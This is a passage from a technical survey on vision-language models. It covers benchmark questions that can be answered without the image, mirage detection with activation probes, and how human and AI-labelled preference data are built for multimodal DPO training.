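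Alibaba released the starting model about nine months before ReXVQA appeared, so the model is unlikely to have memorised the test. It probably learned patterns in how the questions and wrong options were written, which the training and test questions share. The comparison shows that a model can reach the top of this benchmark without being able to interpret an X-ray. It doesn't show that the small model has more knowledge of X-rays than the radiologists, who had not practised on the training questions.

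### Telling the model to guess

To find questions that can be answered without the image, researchers often tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 on MicroVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro with this kind of prompt and with their ordinary blind prompt, which leaves out the image without saying so. Accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks when the model was told to guess. Across MMMU-Pro's 30 subjects, the ordinary prompt did better in 23, worse in five and equally well in two.

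They infer that the model works in two distinct ways, and that it picks up more hidden patterns when it behaves as if an image were there. This inference rests on one model and one change of wording, which is weak evidence, especially since the added sentence also asked for a written reason. The results give stronger support to the practical lesson that a filter relying on open guessing can miss questions a model can answer without the image.

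Gemini-3-Pro's blind accuracy on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM rose when the prompt named the benchmark, which suggests that familiarity with the benchmarks also contributes. The prompts in the main comparison all named the benchmark, so some of the blind accuracy may depend on that cue.

### Earlier filters

Two benchmarks from 2024 tried to exclude questions that don't need the image. For MMStar, Chen and colleagues gave 22,401 questions from six public benchmarks to eight text-only models and kept the questions that at most two models answered correctly. That left 11,607, from which three experts picked 1,500. The filter worked on the models of the time. The best text-only model scored 26.4% on MMStar, against 24.6% for random choice. Subtracting the published gains from the scores shows that none of the 16 multimodal models did much better without images.

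In *MMMU-Pro*, Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) filtered MMMU by having four text-only models try every question ten times. They dropped a question if at least three of the models answered it correctly more than five times. They sampled 1,800 of the remaining questions, from which experts removed 70. They then raised the number of options from four to ten, which lowered GPT-4o's score from 64.7% to 54.0%. They also made a second version of each question as a screenshot or photograph that includes the question text.

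GPT-5.1 and the two Gemini models still answered 45–50% of these questions correctly without images. One reason is that the filter was lenient and kept a question even if two of the four models answered it correctly every time. The newer models also have more knowledge than those of 2024 and may have been trained on the questions, because the benchmark is public. But Asadi and colleagues tested only the four-option form, which is not part of MMMU-Pro's official score. Their result is therefore evidence against the text-only filter, but not against the longer option lists or the screenshots. Even the screenshots may not make the diagrams necessary, because a model can read the question from the picture and still answer without using the diagram beside it.

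The case against MMStar is weaker because Asadi and colleagues did not test it. They argue generally that any public benchmark ends up in the training data of later models. That worry is reasonable, since MMStar's questions were public even before the benchmark existed, but only a new test without the images could show how many of them current models can answer from text.

### B-Clean and its costs

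Asadi and colleagues propose to clean a benchmark for the particular models under comparison. They call the procedure B-Clean:

1. Run each model on the whole benchmark without images and note which questions it answers correctly.
2. Remove every question that at least one of the models got right.
3. Optionally, train a text-only model on the benchmark's training questions and the removed ones, then also remove whatever it answers correctly.
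4. Test all the models with images on what remains.

When applied to GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro without the optional step, the procedure left 428 of 1,730 questions in MMMU-Pro, 514 of 2,000 in MedXpertQA-MM and 240 of 1,042 in MicroVQA.

Many of the removed questions were probably sound. If three models guess independently on a four-option question, at least one is right 58% of the time ($1 - 0.75^3$). *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) applied the rule to ten datasets with five models. The rule flagged 61% of the multiple-choice questions, while pure guessing would have led it to flag 70%. Lucky guesses are rare on open questions other than yes/no ones, and the rule flagged 17.5% of those. Repeating the blind run and removing only the questions a model usually answers correctly would keep many good questions.

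The smaller set also makes rankings less certain. GPT-5.1 was eight points ahead of Gemini-2.5-Pro on the full MMMU-Pro and 1.1 points behind on the cleaned version (67.1% against 68.2%). With 428 questions, each score has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the loss of the eight-point lead is meaningful, but the 1.1-point gap is too small to show which model is better. The two models also swapped places on MedXpertQA-MM, where the gap was small before and after cleaning.

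Scores on a cleaned set have no meaning as absolute measures. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. The filter had removed every question that the model answered correctly without the image, so whenever it repeats its image-free answer on a remaining question, it is wrong. The set also depends on the models used to build it. When Ahmed and colleagues left out one of their five models, the share of flagged questions fell from 46% to as little as 38%. Asadi and colleagues accept this limit and recommend comparing only models used in the cleaning.

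### Looking for mirages inside the model

A model may also rely on the words when the image is present, and this can't be seen from its answer alone. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of it in the activations of two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Activations are the numbers that a network's layers compute. A probe is a small classifier, trained here to predict from the activations whether an answer is mirage-like.

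The researchers labelled an answer mirage-like if the model gave the same answer, in similar words, with and without the image. They labelled it non-mirage if the model expressed uncertainty or said it could not answer when the image was missing. To keep the probe from learning the question's topic, they had GPT-4o-mini reword each question four times and looked for questions where some wordings led to a mirage-like answer and others did not. This gave them pairs with the same image and almost the same question but different labels.

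Linear probes trained on these pairs were 57–75% accurate on the models' main activations, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier that used only the words of the answers was 45–67% accurate. The probes did better in nearly every comparison, so the activations appear to contain information that the wording does not. Probes that compared activations with and without the image reached 97% in one case, but this is less impressive because the labels came from the same comparison.

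Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that models produce mirages either by answering from patterns in the text or by building an internal representation of an image that isn't there. Their evidence is that the probes worked best on VQA-RAD, where 98% of the mirage-like answers were to questions that GPT-5-mini judged to need the image. The share was 58% for MMMU-Pro and about half for MedXpertQA. The question text also lowered Ovis's average confidence in the correct answer on VQA-RAD but raised it on the other two benchmarks. If they are right, removing textual clues from the data would help only with the first kind of mirage.

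They present this as a hypothesis, since they did not change the activations to see whether the answers changed. The labels are also a problem, because the method counts an answer as mirage-like if the model gives it twice, even when the model examined the X-ray and found exactly what the question led it to expect.

### Answerable blind does not mean ignored

The same objection applies to blind tests in general. If a model can answer a question without the image, the question is a poor test of vision, but the model may still use the image when it has one, just as a doctor may guess a diagnosis from a patient's history and still examine the scan. Asadi and colleagues do not claim that models never use images, and their results show that models do use them. GPT-5.1 answered 67.1% of the cleaned MMMU-Pro questions correctly with the images and none without them.

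How much the images add depends on the benchmark. Ahmed and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and two open models with and without the images. With the images, average accuracy rose from 12% to 89% on DocVQA, which asks about scanned documents, and from 9% to 84% on TextVQA, which asks about text in photographs. On MedXpertQA-MM it rose only from 41% to 43%. The figures are rough, because the researchers capped most models' answers at 128 tokens and GPT-5.5 often returned nothing. But the same models gained more than 70 points on two benchmarks and almost nothing on the third, so a low gain can't be a fixed property of the model.

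Showing the model a wrong image is a more direct check than removing the right one. In the main experiments of Ahmed and colleagues, the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered as if the evidence were there for 74% of black images, 38% of wrong images of the same kind, such as another patient's X-ray, and 24% of images of a different kind. The model was therefore responding to the images, since it flagged or described a wrong one more often than it admitted that a black one was empty. Still, accepting 38% of wrong images of the same kind is a serious failure that a blind test would not have revealed. The true rates are probably lower, because the judge model somewhat overcounted answers that treated the evidence as present.

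*Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models in a similar way, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K3. A quarter of the inputs had the right image, so the published rates cannot exceed 75%. Counting only the black and wrong images, Claude Opus 4.8 answered without expressing uncertainty in 76% of cases, Kimi-K3 in 92% and GPT-5.4 in 97%. These figures overstate the rate of mirages, because an accurate description of the wrong image could also count. When the prompt asked the models to state whether the image matched the question, they wrongly accepted only 15%, 16% and 24% of the black and wrong images, in the same order. So these models can often detect a wrong image, but they rarely mention it unless asked.

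These results suggest that the problem persisted in models newer than those in *Mirage*. However, neither study repeats the six-benchmark comparison in *Mirage* or tests GPT-6, Claude Fable or Gemini 4.

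## Collecting preference judgements from people

Researchers at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and other institutions released MM-RLHF, a large dataset of human preference judgements, in February 2025. More than 50 annotators ranked models' answers to about 30,000 questions, which gave over 120,000 preference pairs.

### Choosing the questions

*MM-RLHF* started with more than 10 million questions about images from existing training sets. About 84% were classed as short because GPT-4o answered them in fewer than 128 characters. Another 12% needed longer answers, and 4% were multiple choice. A random sample would have contained few requests for descriptions or explanations, so the paper used a fixed 4:5:1 ratio of long, short and multiple-choice questions.

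The team then used CLIP to turn each image into a vector, grouped the vectors into 100 clusters of similar images and drew questions at random from every cluster to keep common subjects from dominating the sample. They kept questions with similar wording because the answer to a question like "What is happening here?" depends on the picture.

The final selection has 9,575 long, 12,063 short and 2,125 multiple-choice questions about images, plus 4,235 about videos and 1,999 on safety. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Qwen2-VL-72B and LLaVA-OneVision-72B answered each image and safety question. Three models answered each video question.

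### Ranking the answers and rescuing ties

Annotators scored every answer on three five-level scales: faithfulness to the image, helpfulness, and ethics, which includes safety, privacy and fairness. They noted the reasons for their scores, then ranked all the answers to each question and explained the ranking. The guidelines required them to consider all three dimensions but set no weights, so they had to decide for themselves whether, for example, a detailed answer with one small visual error was better than a correct but unhelpful one.

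Ranking four answers gives up to six pairs, and ranking three gives up to three, because tied answers do not form a pair. Without ties, the models' answers would have yielded about 167,000 pairs. The published figure is 120,000, or about four per question, and ties probably explain much of the shortfall. Pairs from one question also share an image and several answers, so they carry less information than the same number of separate comparisons.

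Annotators turned ties into preference pairs in two ways. If all the answers were equally poor, the annotator wrote a correct one to use as the chosen answer. If they were equally good, the annotator created a rejected answer by introducing an error, such as a wrong option in a multiple-choice question or a false detail in a description. For example, if every model correctly described a red bus, the annotator could change "red" to "blue".

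Having annotators write a correct answer is especially useful for questions that no model can handle. One geometry question did not give enough information to find the length of a side. Qwen2-VL and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to solve it anyway, and GPT-4o's automatic ranking put Qwen2-VL's wrong answer first. The human annotator pointed out that the question had no solution. Errors planted by annotators are a weaker substitute for real ones, because people may not invent the kinds of mistakes that models make. *MM-RLHF* reports no experiment that separates pairs with human-written answers or planted errors from the others, so their contribution is unknown.

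### The cost in hours

The annotation took two months. Eight specialists in multimodal research supported the annotators and checked samples of their work, and the team had poor samples annotated again. A long question about an image took more than 8 minutes on average. The 9,575 long questions therefore required at least

$$\frac{9{,}575 \times 8}{60} \approx 1{,}277 \text{ hours}.$$

An appendix to the paper gives an average of 6 minutes for a long answer, which would lower the total to about 958 hours. Both estimates cover only a third of the questions and exclude the checking. Divided among 50 people, 1,277 hours is about 26 hours each. If the annotators worked close to full time for two months, they spent most of that time on work the estimates leave out.

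Ranking several answers at once takes much less time per pair, because the annotator has to study the image only once. Ranking four answers to a long question takes 8 minutes and gives six pairs if there are no ties, or 80 seconds per pair. But more answers per question do not add new images or subjects, and those take a lot of annotation time. At the same speed, 200,000 long questions would take about 26,700 hours, or roughly 13 years of full-time work for one person.

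### How often annotators agree

*MM-RLHF* gives no figure for how often its annotators agreed with one another. In *Align Anything*, Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2024) measured agreement for eight combinations of input and output by having 10 annotators compare the two answers in each of 100 pairs per combination. They then measured agreement again with written feedback, which consists of a critique of each answer and suggestions for improving it.

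| Task | Agreement without written feedback | With written feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Text question, text answer | 73.2% | 74.1% |
| Text and image, text answer | 62.5% | 70.5% |
| Text and video, text answer | 62.1% | 67.2% |
| Text and audio, text answer | 61.8% | 68.6% |
| Text and image, text and image answer | 62.7% | 68.3% |
| Text prompt, generated image | 63.2% | 69.2% |
| Text prompt, generated video | 60.8% | 65.8% |
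| Text prompt, generated audio | 58.7% | 64.3% |

Two people who choose at random agree half the time, so the 58.7% agreement for generated audio is 8.7 points above chance. The gap between text and everything else is fairly clear, but the order of the other seven tasks is uncertain because most of their figures have a spread of five to eight points either way.

It is unclear from the description whether the percentages measure how often annotators agreed with each other or how often they agreed with the labels already in the dataset. People produced those labels with help from GPT-4o on text and images and Gemini 1.5 Pro on video and audio.

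Written feedback raised agreement among annotators by five to eight points on every task except plain text, where it made little difference. Agreement perhaps rose because a critique draws everyone's attention to the same details, such as a miscounted object. But if the annotators read the same critique, it may also have nudged them towards the same verdict, which would raise agreement even if the critique was wrong. Ji and colleagues also use the feedback for training, and their results suggest that it helps.

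Agreement depends on the pairs being compared and the rules for judging them, as well as on the type of content. In *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026), three people compared 400 pairs of generated images and could declare a tie. When two of them both picked an image, they picked the same one 83.8% of the time, compared with 63.2% for generated images in *Align Anything*. The tie option probably raised this figure by removing doubtful cases. With ties included as a third verdict, Fleiss' kappa was only 0.49, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

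### From disagreement to wrong labels

An agreement rate can be turned into a rough error rate. Suppose that one answer in each pair is truly better, and that every annotator picks it with probability $p$, independently of the others. Two annotators agree if both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate $a$ is

$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad p = \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}.$$

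For text, 73.2% agreement implies that a single annotator is wrong about 16% of the time. The error rate is 25% for questions about images and 29% for generated audio. With written feedback, the image and audio rates fall to 18% and 23%. The calculation also works if the annotators were compared with the dataset's labels, as long as those labels were wrong as often as the annotators.

The assumption that every pair has a better answer is a strong one. If everyone agreed on a quarter of the pairs and the rest were toss-ups, agreement would also be 62.5%. Most of the disagreement would then come from taste or chance, and few labels would be mistakes.

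If annotators are each independently wrong 25% of the time, a majority vote of three cuts the error rate to 16%, and a vote of five cuts it to 10%. If the pair is a toss-up, extra votes add cost without producing a meaningful label, so it is better to record a tie. *HPSv3* (2025), which introduced a dataset of preferences between generated images, combined voting with selection. It required annotators to pass a test based on professional artists' judgements, had 9 to 19 of them judge each pair in the main part of the dataset, and used only pairs with a confidence level above 95% for training. This produces cleaner labels, but it multiplies the work and discards the pairs on which people's tastes differ.

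Wrong labels affect both training and testing. If a quarter of the labels are wrong at random, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry probability for the better answer is 0.75, even if that answer is obviously better. This corresponds to a reward difference of 1.1 between the two answers, compared with 1.7 when 16% of the labels are wrong. A reward model trained on the noisier labels therefore learns to separate good and bad answers less sharply. If the same labels are used for testing, a perfect judge would match only 75% of them.

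### Correcting an answer instead of ranking it

Annotators disagree partly because ranking makes them weigh different kinds of error, such as a wrong colour in one answer against a miscount of people in the other. For RLHF-V, Yu, Yao and colleagues avoided this comparison by asking annotators to correct a single answer. The multimodal model Muffin answered about 1,400 prompts, and annotators rewrote the passages that did not fit the image. The corrected version became the chosen answer and the original the rejected one.

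The answers averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrections. About 41% of the corrections concerned objects, 20% positions and 17% numbers, and most of the rest concerned attributes and actions. Because the original and corrected answers share most of their wording, a model has fewer chances to learn an irrelevant preference, such as one for longer answers.

Ordinary DPO gives every token the same weight. RLHF-V's version gives more weight to the corrected passages by replacing the log-probability of an answer with a weighted average:

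$$\log \pi(y \mid x,I) = \frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{t \in u} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t},x,I) + \gamma \sum_{t \in c} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t},x,I)\Big], \qquad N = |u| + \gamma |c|.$$

Here $u$ is the set of unchanged tokens, $c$ is the set of changed ones, and $\gamma$ is 5. If 10 of an answer's 60 tokens differ, those 10 receive half the total weight instead of a sixth. Dividing by $N$ prevents longer answers from getting higher scores.

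Only about half of Muffin's improvement in the human evaluation, from 74.7% to 55.5%, came from the corrections. Before the preference stage, the researchers tuned the model on VQAv2, a collection of short questions about images with human-written answers, which alone brought the rate down to 65.1%. Plain DPO on the corrected answers lowered it to 57.5%, and the extra weighting lowered it by another two points, or about three of the 146 test answers. The weighting probably had little effect because plain DPO already concentrates on the corrections. The words before the first correction are the same in both answers, so they cancel out of the loss.

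The paper's headline 34.8% reduction in hallucination covers only invented or wrongly described objects. The share of answers containing these errors fell from 33.6% to 21.9%. For all kinds of error, the relative reduction was 26%.

Corrections appeared to use annotators' time well. Trained on only 200 of them, Muffin had about the same hallucination rate as when it was trained on 2,200 ranked pairs from an earlier dataset, LLaVA-RLHF. But the corrections addressed Muffin's own mistakes, while the ranked answers came from a LLaVA model. When Yu, Yao and colleagues used the corrections to train LLaVA instead, its hallucination rate fell by only a relative 5.9%. Some of the advantage may therefore have come from training a model on corrections of its own errors.

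A corrected answer also stays close to the level of detail the model can manage. In another experiment, the researchers trained their model to imitate 1,200 image descriptions by the stronger GPT-4V. It then mentioned 1.8 times as many objects, but its hallucination rate rose from 55.5% to 75.3% because it had learned to write in more detail without being able to recognise more. However, small corrections rarely teach a model to mention something it missed. GPT-4V's answers named 2.1 times as many objects as RLHF-V's, and the LLaVA model that Amirloo and colleagues trained on RLHF-V corrections also left more out.

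A correction cannot show which of two accurate answers people would rather read, so it cannot fully replace ranking. Some developers combine the two. For Llama 3.1, annotators rated answers on a seven-point scale and could also edit the chosen one, according to a 2025 survey by Yu and colleagues.

### Charts, large images and languages

Three of the four human-labelled datasets in the 2025 survey deal only with hallucination:

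| Dataset | Size | Subject | Annotators' task |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF-V | 1,400 | Hallucination | Correct the wrong passages |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 10,000 | Hallucination | Choose between answers |
| M-HalDetect | 16,000 | Hallucination | Mark errors clause by clause |
| MM-RLHF | 120,000 pairs | Images, video and safety | Score and rank three or four answers |

MM-RLHF includes a modest number of questions on charts, mathematics and text in images, which the other three largely leave out. Its multiple-choice group, which includes mathematics and text-reading problems, makes up only 7% of the questions. It has no separate audio tasks.

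MM-RLHF contains few very large images because the researchers selected images by content, not resolution. They think this is probably why training on the dataset did not significantly improve results on high-resolution tests. Such tests may depend on details like a small sign in the corner of a street scene, which also take annotators longer to find.

The survey's overview does not list the languages of the datasets. The published prompts for RLHF-V are all in English, and *MM-RLHF* mentions its experts' strong English, so both datasets are probably mostly or entirely English. It is unclear whether the preferences they record also apply to images with text in another script, or to readers who expect a different style of answer. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their 45 annotators were not diverse enough, which may limit how well the data represent people's preferences.

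### Is 200,000 still the limit?

Taken literally, the survey's statement that no public, fully human-labelled multimodal dataset exceeded 200,000 samples was already out of date in March 2025. *Human Preference Score v2* (2023) describes HPD v2, which has 798,000 human choices between images, nearly all generated from text prompts. It also lists Pick-a-Pic, which has 584,000 choices made by users of a web application. *UrbanAlign* (2026) lists both as public preference datasets. *HPSv3* followed in August 2025 with 1.17 million comparisons, including some labelled by Midjourney users.

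Whether a dataset exceeds 200,000 samples depends partly on what counts as a sample. Most of HPD v2's choices come from about 108,000 groups of four images. One person ranked each group, and each ranking yields six pairwise comparisons. If each group counts as one sample, HPD v2 has fewer than 200,000. Pick-a-Pic and HPSv3 exceed 200,000 without deriving multiple comparisons from each ranking, because their annotators or users chose between images directly.

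These datasets record which picture people prefer, a choice they can often make at a glance. They contain no written answers to questions about an image. MM-RLHF's 120,000 pairs still appear to be the largest public collection of such answers labelled entirely by people, so the survey's statement probably holds in this narrower sense. *Align Anything* has 200,000 examples, but AI models helped to label them.

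Larger private collections may exist. *Aligning Large Vision-Language Models by Deep Reinforcement Learning and Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that companies such as OpenAI, Meta and Google pay heavily for large annotated datasets and rarely release them.

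## Preference data labelled by models

Human judgements are slow and expensive, so many developers have a model compare the answers instead. An and colleagues identify the move from human to AI-assisted feedback as one of the clear trends in the field. Price explains much of this move. In *VLFeedback*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2024) paid $0.004 per question for grades from OpenAI's GPT-4V, and they list human labels in LLaVA-RLHF at $0.50. At those prices, 82,400 questions cost about $330 instead of $41,200. (Their text gives a smaller ratio, 1 to 45, which does not match these figures.) The usefulness of the resulting pairs depends on both the source of the answers and the grader.

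### Grading answers from many models

VLFeedback has 82,400 questions and instructions about 67,000 images. They come from existing datasets of conversations, academic tasks, medical images and attempts to provoke unsafe answers. *Silkie* (2023), the first paper on the dataset, gives its size as 80,000. The researchers made the pairs as follows:

1. For each question, they drew at least four models at random from a pool of twelve, which included GPT-4V, Qwen-VL-Chat and several versions of LLaVA, and had each one answer.
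2. They sent GPT-4V the image, the question and four answers in one request. It rated every answer for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics, and gave its reasons.
3. They averaged the three ratings and paired the answers, with the higher average as the chosen one. They discarded ties.

Four answers to each question give up to six pairs, so the questions could have produced about 494,000 pairs. The dataset has 399,400, and ties probably account for most of the difference.

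Li and colleagues used these pairs to train Qwen-VL-Chat with DPO and called the result Silkie. Its score rose from 2.89 to 3.02 on MMHal-Bench and from 45.7 to 49.9 on MM-Vet, a set of open questions that each require several skills. The grades reflected more than an answer's length or which model wrote it. Training on them raised the score on the perception part of MME, a large yes/no test, from 1,439 to 1,540, while always choosing the longest answer lowered it to 1,334 and always choosing GPT-4V's answer lowered it to 1,210. Supervised training on GPT-4V's answers did better than training on the grades on this test (1,583) and on MM-Vet (50.7), but it made the model worse at two reasoning tests, MathVista and MMMU.

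In a check of 200 pairs, GPT-4V agreed with human annotators 76% of the time (with a margin of error of about six points), as often as the annotators agreed with each other. GPT-4V also graded its own answers, giving them an average of 4.70 out of 5, compared with 3.95 for the next-best model. GPT-4V was by far the strongest model in the pool, so it probably deserved most of that lead, but the data cannot show how much of it.

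### Checking one claim at a time

Grading a whole answer is difficult for a weaker, open model, so *RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gave such a model the easier task of checking one claim at a time. The model to be trained, LLaVA 1.5 with seven billion parameters, answered each question several times with different random seeds. A small language model then split every answer into factual claims, left out opinions, and turned each claim into a yes/no question. The labeller, a 34-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT model, answered these yes/no questions.

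A claim $c$ counts as rejected if the labeller gives "no" a higher probability than "yes". The score of an answer $y$ is minus the number of its rejected claims:

$$S(y) = -\,\big|\{c \in y : p_{\text{no}}(c) > p_{\text{yes}}(c)\}\big|.$$

Suppose a photograph shows a red bus at a stop, a wet road and two cyclists. Answer A is "A red bus stands at a stop on a wet road, and two cyclists pass it." Answer B is "A red bus stands at a stop on a wet road, and three cyclists pass it, one with a dog in her basket." With made-up probabilities, the check could go like this:

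| Claim | Answer | "Yes" | "No" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is a red bus | A and B | 0.97 | 0.02 | Accepted |
| The bus is at a stop | A and B | 0.81 | 0.17 | Accepted |
| The road is wet | A and B | 0.90 | 0.08 | Accepted |
| Two cyclists are passing the bus | A | 0.46 | 0.52 | Rejected |
| Three cyclists are passing the bus | B | 0.12 | 0.86 | Rejected |
| One cyclist has a dog in her basket | B | 0.04 | 0.95 | Rejected |

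Answer A has one rejected claim and scores −1. Answer B has two and scores −2, so A becomes the chosen answer and B the rejected one. The labeller was wrong about the two cyclists, but the pair is still ordered correctly. The narrow rejection in A lowered the score as much as each firm one in B, because the score depends only on the number of rejected claims.

An answer that said only "There is a red bus" would score 0 and beat both. To limit this bias toward short answers, the researchers dropped pairs whose chosen answer was too short, until the chosen and rejected answers differed in length by less than a word on average. They also tried scoring by the share of rejected claims instead of the number, but people agreed with fewer of the resulting pairs (83.3% against 96.7%), possibly because adding safe, obvious claims lowers the share.

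Splitting the answers into claims made a large difference. With one overall grade per answer instead, people agreed with 66.7% of the pairs. A model trained on those pairs hallucinated objects in 53.1% of its answers on Object HalBench, hardly better than the original model's 54.5%, while training with claim-by-claim labels lowered the rate to 20.6%. The agreement figures run high because a pair counts as correct even if the chosen answer is only as good as the other. By this measure VLFeedback reaches 92.3%, far above the 76% in its own paper. RLAIF-V's agreement figures are also all multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests a very small sample.

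The full procedure has four rounds, each with 4,000 questions and fresh answers from the latest version of the model. It lowered the hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 54.5% to 10.5%. In the human evaluation of 146 answers introduced by RLHF-V, the share with any hallucination fell from 67.1% to 44.5%, a much smaller relative reduction. Collecting the data took 48 hours on eight A100 processors, and training took six hours.

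### Similarity scores, self-grading and missing images

CLIP-DPO replaces the grader with CLIP, which turns the image into a vector $u$ and the answer into a vector $v$. The matching score is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$s(I,y) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

The answer with the higher score becomes the chosen one. This is fast, but the original CLIP accepts at most 77 tokens of text and compresses them into one vector, so a wrong number in a long description may barely change the score. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a comparison in which CLIP-DPO lowered the share of AMBER descriptions that mention an object absent from the image from 35.5% to 16.6%, while accuracy at reading text in photographs (TextVQA) fell from 58.2% to 56.4%.

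Yu and colleagues' 2025 survey describes SIMA, in which the model being trained answers a question more than once and then judges its own answers. This needs no outside model, but the model may miss the same errors when grading that it missed when answering. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models* that a model still in training is not a reliable observer of images. They are criticising methods that let the model decide which words to emphasise, but the objection also applies to self-grading.

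Self-grading can still work if the task is easy enough. In *RLAIF-V*, the 12-billion-parameter OmniLMM checked the claims in its own answers, and training on the results lowered its hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 19.4% to 4.5%. In a human evaluation, the share of answers with a hallucination fell from 52.7% to 35.6%.

MMPR is a dataset of reasoning problems and other tasks from the developers of the InternVL models. Many of its preference pairs are made without a grader. If a question has a known answer, a program pairs a response that reaches it with one that does not. For open questions, the model first writes a response with access to the image. The developers then cut that response off halfway and have the model finish it without the image. The original is the chosen answer, and the new version is the rejected one.

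For the photograph of green bananas, the first half might be "The bananas on the counter are". Without the picture, the model is likely to continue with "ripe and yellow". The pair therefore targets the language prior directly, and its two answers share an opening and a style. But nobody checks that the new ending is worse, and if the bananas had been ripe, it would have been correct. Mixed preference optimisation, the training method that uses MMPR, combines DPO with other losses. Silkie, RLAIF-V, CLIP-DPO and SIMA all use the standard DPO loss, so they differ mainly in their preference pairs.

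### Why text the model would not write teaches it little

Training answers are on-policy if they come from the model being trained, and off-policy if another model or a person wrote them. DPO accepts both, but they affect the model differently. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, explain this with the gradient of the loss, which sets how training changes the parameters. For one pair it is

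$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x,I) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x,I)\big],$$

where $m$ is the margin. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is the weight of the pair. It starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the margin grows. The margin measures how far the probabilities have moved from the reference model's, not how high they are.

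Suppose GPT-4V writes a chosen sentence containing ten words to which the model being trained assigns a probability of 1 in 100,000 each. Training raises each probability to 1 in 1,000. The sentence's log-ratio is then $10 \times \ln 100 \approx 46$, which adds 4.6 to the margin if $\beta$ is 0.1. The pair's weight drops from 0.5 to 0.01, so training on it almost stops, although the model would still practically never write the sentence.

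If the model wrote the sentence itself and gave each of the ten words a probability of 0.3, the log-ratio would reach only 12 even if training made all ten certain. That would add 1.2 to the margin and leave the weight at 0.23, so the pair keeps affecting training until the model actually prefers the sentence. If the rejected answer contains an error the model would never make, lowering that answer's probability further does not change what the model writes.

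Yang and colleagues also note that the penalty $D_{\text{KL}}$ grows without limit as the reference model's probability for an answer approaches zero, and conclude that a strictly off-policy answer can never be learned. That conclusion is too strong for real models, which give every token some probability. The optimal policy multiplies an answer's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward, before rescaling. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a lead of one reward point therefore multiplies the answer's odds by about 22,000. This makes a one-in-a-thousand answer likely, but raises the probability of a one-in-ten-billion answer to only about two in a million.

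On-policy pairs are less useful for correcting errors that a model makes often. If a model mentions a non-existent chair in nine answers out of ten, two sampled answers will both mention it 81% of the time. Only 18% of the pairs differ on the chair and can be used to train the model to leave it out. Yang and colleagues think this is why RLAIF-V needs many examples and several rounds.

### Experiments with on-policy answers

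Yang and colleagues tried to combine expert corrections with on-policy training in a method called OPA-DPO. LLaVA-1.5 answered 4,800 questions, and GPT-4V corrected the wrong sentences with as few changes as possible. The researchers then used supervised training on the corrected answers, and on reference answers from the RLAIF-V dataset, to make the model likely to write this text. Next, they ran DPO with the newly tuned model as the reference. The answers were "on-policy" in the sense that the model had become likely to write them, although it had not written them itself.

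The table shows the results for the seven-billion-parameter model as percentages, with both hallucination rates counted by description.

| Training | AMBER rate | AMBER coverage | Object HalBench rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7 | 51.6 | 55.7 |
| Supervised step only | 23.2 | 52.8 | 28.0 |
| DPO only | 22.6 | 48.0 | 23.0 |
| Both | 11.6 | 47.9 | 13.0 |

Combining the supervised step with DPO gave clearly the lowest hallucination rates, with almost the same coverage as DPO alone. But the supervised step also helps without DPO, so the low rates alone do not show that this step makes DPO work better. If each step removed the same fraction of errors with or without the other, the combined rate would be about 15% on AMBER and 11.6% on Object HalBench. The actual rate was lower than this on AMBER and slightly higher on Object HalBench. For the 13-billion-parameter model, both rates were lower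 than estimated.

More direct evidence comes from 200 answers that GPT-4V had heavily revised. Ordinary DPO hardly changed the probability that the model gave to the words in these answers, as expected from the gradient. When the supervised step came before DPO, that probability rose substantially.

SENTINEL, a method by Peng and colleagues, keeps the model's own wording and works one sentence at a time. The model writes several candidates for the next sentence of an image description. A program extracts the objects mentioned in each candidate, and two object detectors, Grounding DINO and YOLO-World, search the image for them. A sentence counts as hallucinated if both detectors miss the same object, and as correct if both find every object. The program ignores objects on which the detectors disagree. A correct sentence and a hallucinated one form a preference pair. SENTINEL then adds the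 correct sentence to the description and moves on to the next.

Training on 8,600 such pairs reduced LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rate from 52.7% to 4.3% on Object HalBench and from 35.5% to 14.6% on AMBER. Its MM-Vet score rose slightly, from 31.0 to 32.6. The method probably has an advantage on Object HalBench because its detectors check the same kind of error that the benchmark counts. The paper does not report AMBER's coverage score, so the model's descriptions may also have become less complete.

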